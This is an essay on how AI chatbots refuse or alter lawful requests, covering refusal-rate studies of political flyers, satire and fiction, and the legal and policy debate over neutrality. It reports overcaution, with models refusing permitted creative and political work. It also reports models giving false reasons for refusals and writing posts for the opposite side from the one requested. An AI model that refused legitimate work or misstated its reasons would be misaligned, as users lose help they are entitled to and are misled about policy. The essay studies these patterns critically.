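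The researchers also gathered 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation in creative work and analysed some of them. Users generally agreed that the tools blocked plainly malicious requests. But according to a summary by the University of Chicago, novelists complained that the tools blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories, and some users found that identical requests got different results. One described being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and giving up on the tool. People are more likely to post about bad experiences than good ones, so these complaints don't show how common such refusals are. But counts of refusals would also be incomplete, because users who stop asking no longer appear in them.

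### Tests of political speech

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank based at Vanderbilt University, has tested chatbots on lawful but controversial subjects since early 2024. In its first test, six chatbots refused more than 40 per cent of requests. Some would write a Facebook post for one side of a dispute but not the other. When the think tank repeated the test in 2025, the refusal rate was about 25 per cent. Published accounts of the first test differ on the number of prompts, with 268 in Mchangama's article and 140 in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AI chatbots refuse to produce 'controversial' output* (2024), so these percentages are better evidence that refusals fell than of exactly how much they fell.

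For a larger report in October 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent 64 prompts to one model from each of the eight companies. Some asked for the arguments behind a view, and others asked for a Facebook post promoting it. The subjects included reparations for slavery, the war in Ukraine and whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory.

| Model | Arguments supplied | Facebook posts written | All prompts |
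|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% |

The average refusal rate was about 17 per cent. The share of prompts answered by Anthropic's model rose from 36 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent, and the share answered by Google's rose from 46 to 91 per cent. Six of the models supplied every argument, but five of those six refused to write some of the posts. They were more willing to explain a controversial opinion than to help someone campaign for it. Only the two Chinese models refused to supply arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre.

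The researchers chose the subjects themselves, sent each prompt once, wrote only in English and didn't continue the conversations. Greene and Shapiro (2025), in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, tried to avoid hand-picked subjects by generating questions automatically from news headlines. They got no outright refusals. But when they asked for a social media post answering "no" to a question, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote one answering "yes" 22 per cent of the time. When they asked for a "yes" post, OpenAI's model wrote a "no" post 11 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's did so 13 per cent of the time.

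Greene and Shapiro treat these reversals as a softer form of moderation, which a count of refusals would miss. They blame the companies' design choices, reasoning that the models' training data probably differ little. That is an inference, and some of the reversals may be failures to follow instructions. Another model, GPT-4o, classified which side each post took and may have made mistakes.

The Future of Free Speech's October report, *That Violates My Policies*, also ranks six jurisdictions by how well their laws protect speech made with AI. The United States comes first, followed by the European Union, Brazil, South Korea, India and China. Among the models, Grok 4 came first with 65 per cent, partly because it answered every prompt. Within months, Grok was producing images on X that undressed strangers. The test could not have predicted this because it used only lawful requests for text.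 It also gives a model full marks for answering every prompt, whether its maker thought carefully about free expression or just neglected to add safeguards.

### Flyers against kings and presidents

The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, examined political criticism in more detail. For its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), researchers tested ten models from six companies. A Meta-funded trust pays for the Board, and one of the ten models was Meta's, but the Board says the company had no part in the research.

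The researchers chose five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each, they picked four targets: a high office, a named leader, an institution and the government as a whole. They asked every model for a flyer criticising the target and a limerick satirising it. In five more prompts, they asked for opinions or for material about violence. They sent each prompt five times, in English and from Australia, and received 13,524 usable responses. Software classified each response as refusal or compliance, agreeing with human reviewers on 97 per cent of a test sample.

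Models refused 14 per cent of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive jurisdictions and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for a restrictive jurisdiction. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten jurisdictions, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 27. But models refused 41 per cent of requests for opinions in both groups.

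The reasons the models gave often didn't match their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, once on the ground that it couldn't criticise him "or any other specific political leader". Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Other refusals cited local law, such as Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable evidence of why a model refused. They can also lead users to believe in a company policy that doesn't exist.

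The Board says it can't determine the cause. Models may have absorbed the pattern from their training data or acquired it in later safety training, or companies may have restricted them deliberately. Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, which suggests that models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems rather than to the law. The researchers switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters and did not test consumer chatbots, whose refusal rates may be different. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, goes a little further in *An Export We Don't Want*, calling it "the clear implication" that the models somehow reflect repressive countries' restrictions.

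Some refusals may have been attempts to protect the user. The flyer prompt began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably infer that somebody would hand out the flyer there. In Bangkok, a person who did so could go to prison. The Board's example of people in Brisbane demonstrating against events in China therefore does not quite match the prompt. The limerick prompt mentioned no protest, and models refused it less often. But even if the user is in danger, a refusal fails the test of necessity, because the model could warn the user and let them decide whether to take the risk.

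Calvert (2026) says in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the findings deserve serious attention from defenders of free speech. They do, even though no cause has been proven, because an Australian who can't get help with a lawful flyer is in the same position whether a government asked for the restriction or nobody intended it.

### When considering purpose protects speech

Considering purpose can protect free expression. A tool that can't consider it has to restrict speech by its content, and simple content rules block a great deal of legitimate work. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, note that automated filters have a history of wrongly flagging writing by and about marginalised people. A filter that reacts to a slur will stop someone who describes being called it as well as someone who uses it as an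 insult.

Suppose a history teacher asks for a worksheet that reproduces an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, with questions about how it misled its readers. A rule against certain words would block the worksheet because of the leaflet. A model that considers the whole request can identify the purpose from the questions. Because the questions are part of the work, they are better evidence than a claim to be a teacher. If the user is lying and removes the questions, he has a leaflet he could have found in an archive. A request for new antisemitic slogans "for a lesson" deserves more caution, because someone could use them immediately.

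International standards already take purpose into account. The Rabat Plan of Action, UN guidance on when hate speech amounts to criminal incitement, lists six factors: the context, the speaker's status, the intent to incite, the content and form, how far the speech spreads and how likely it is to cause harm. A keyword rule checks only a small part of the content. Yet Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that no company's hate-speech policy made a clear exception for journalism. Google came closest, saying it "may make exceptions" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, but it didn't explain how it would decide.

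Satire about violence is a harder case. The Board's researchers asked for a limerick "depicting or endorsing violence" against a leader and, separately, for a reasoned argument that such violence was justified. Across both kinds of request, models refused 94 per cent of those about permissive jurisdictions and 92 per cent of those about restrictive ones. Refusing to justify an attack on a real person is easy to defend. But the researchers would have accepted even cartoonish violence in the limerick, such as a president losing a custard-pie fight. A model that considered what satirists usually want could have written that verse without endorsing anything.

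In violent fiction, the requester's purpose often matters less than how much detail the text gives. A novelist writing about a massacre in a medieval town needs to describe the fear and the smoke, and that scene is harmless whoever asked for it. If a character poisons a rival, a safe-completion can describe the murder convincingly without giving the real dose.

Documentary reconstruction is the hardest of these cases. A film-maker may want a realistic picture of a prison beating that witnesses described but nobody photographed, and a propagandist may make an identical request in order to pass the picture off as a photograph. In that case, adding a visible label or using an obviously drawn style would be milder than refusing. An honest film-maker would have little reason to object, because documentaries normally tell viewers when they are watching a reconstruction.

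In each of these cases, the toolmaker can start with a rule about content and allow exceptions where there is good evidence of a legitimate purpose. Inferring intent then lets people say more. Satirists may have to explain their jokes to the model, which may recognise satire more readily when the target is familiar, but the keyword rule would have refused them all.

### A company's own speech

The usual legal reply is that a private company isn't the state, so a user Anthropic refuses has no First Amendment claim. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accept this and add that companies have their own freedom of expression. If a government ordered a company to write protest flyers, the company could object that it was being forced to speak.

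American companies rely heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social networks could moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. But the Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. It also left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

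The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that free-speech protection also covers what AI tools produce. It cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay group. The Court held that speakers don't lose protection by combining many voices or by lacking one precise message. The comparison is reasonable, but *Hurley* was not about a machine that writes on request.

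Later rulings have differed. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that would have made social networks show minors information about the alleged health effects of social media use (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025)). According to AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*, the judge cited *Moody* for the idea that moderation is expressive, and Colorado appealed. In August 2026 another federal judge declined to block California's rules on personalised feeds, which TikTok, Meta and YouTube had challenged (Davila, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026)).

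A lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on AI discrimination raises the question more directly. In April 2026 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law until the court ruled on a motion that xAI had yet to file, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The suspension did not decide whether an AI system's output is the company's speech. Companies may not always want to argue that it is, since Section 230 protection is harder to claim for their own speech.

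A company can have a legal right to refuse a request and still be wrong to refuse it. A newspaper may lawfully reject every letter from supporters of one party, but its readers may justly call that unfair. The idea that the content is the company's own speech is also less convincing for a flyer than for a news feed. People who read a flyer denouncing the king of Thailand would attribute it to the protesters who handed it out, and few would think it expressed Anthropic's views.

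The Board also gives the reach of AI models as a reason to expect more of AI companies than of one newspaper. Many businesses build products on the same few models, so a refusal trained into a model can reappear in a bank's assistant or a writing app, and the product's owner may find that refusal hard to remove.

Companies can answer that they are giving the public what it wants. The Future of Free Speech surveyed 33 countries, and in every one, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI make content that might, for example, offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Mchangama replies that democracies must protect unpopular speech. That is a strong reason for governments not to ban such content, but a weaker reason for every company to produce it. A company that declines to mock religion could still publish the rule and tell users when it applies. The Board similarly wants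 companies to disclose government demands that affect their models and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer.

### Neutral between viewpoints

In American politics, a "neutral" AI tool usually means an even-handed one. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It calls for language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" (Government Executive, 2025). The order covers models that federal agencies buy and also requires those models to be truthful. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said the order's main target was diversity, equity and inclusion.

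Greene and Shapiro mention the kind of complaint that led to such demands. In 2023, critics said that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. OpenAI could have fixed this even-handedly by having ChatGPT write both poems or neither, but only writing both helps people express themselves. An assistant can also be even-handed while making intent-based refusals. One that refuses to forge evidence for landlords, whatever their party, is neutral in the order's sense, though it isn't purpose-blind.

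A company may also try to be even-handed by training its model not to take sides. The Board suggests this is a likely reason some models, including Anthropic's, often declined to say whether a government deserved support. A user loses little when a model withholds its opinion, because the opinion was never the user's. The user loses more when a model refuses to write the user's own flyer, and the Board found that models treated critics of different governments very unequally when handling such requests.

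The order remains in force. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to carry it out, and they had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The Department of Energy passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May 2026 in *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, Vought's memo encourages but doesn't require compliance for national security systems, and it will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office acts. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

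A government that buys software can reasonably specify what it wants, and companies remain free to sell different models to everyone else. A proposal published in July by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, would apply much more broadly. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that a company might be deceiving consumers under the proposal if it steered its model towards undisclosed ideological aims. Calvert points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The campaign group Free Press told the agency that the plan was an unconstitutional attempt to police speech (Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026)).

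The human-rights test applies directly to the FTC because it is part of a state. "Ideological" is at least as vague as "hateful" in a company's policy, and an official could easily apply it to an answer they dislike. The proposal is easier to defend if the emphasis is on "undisclosed", because a company could then give its model any political slant as long as it told its customers.
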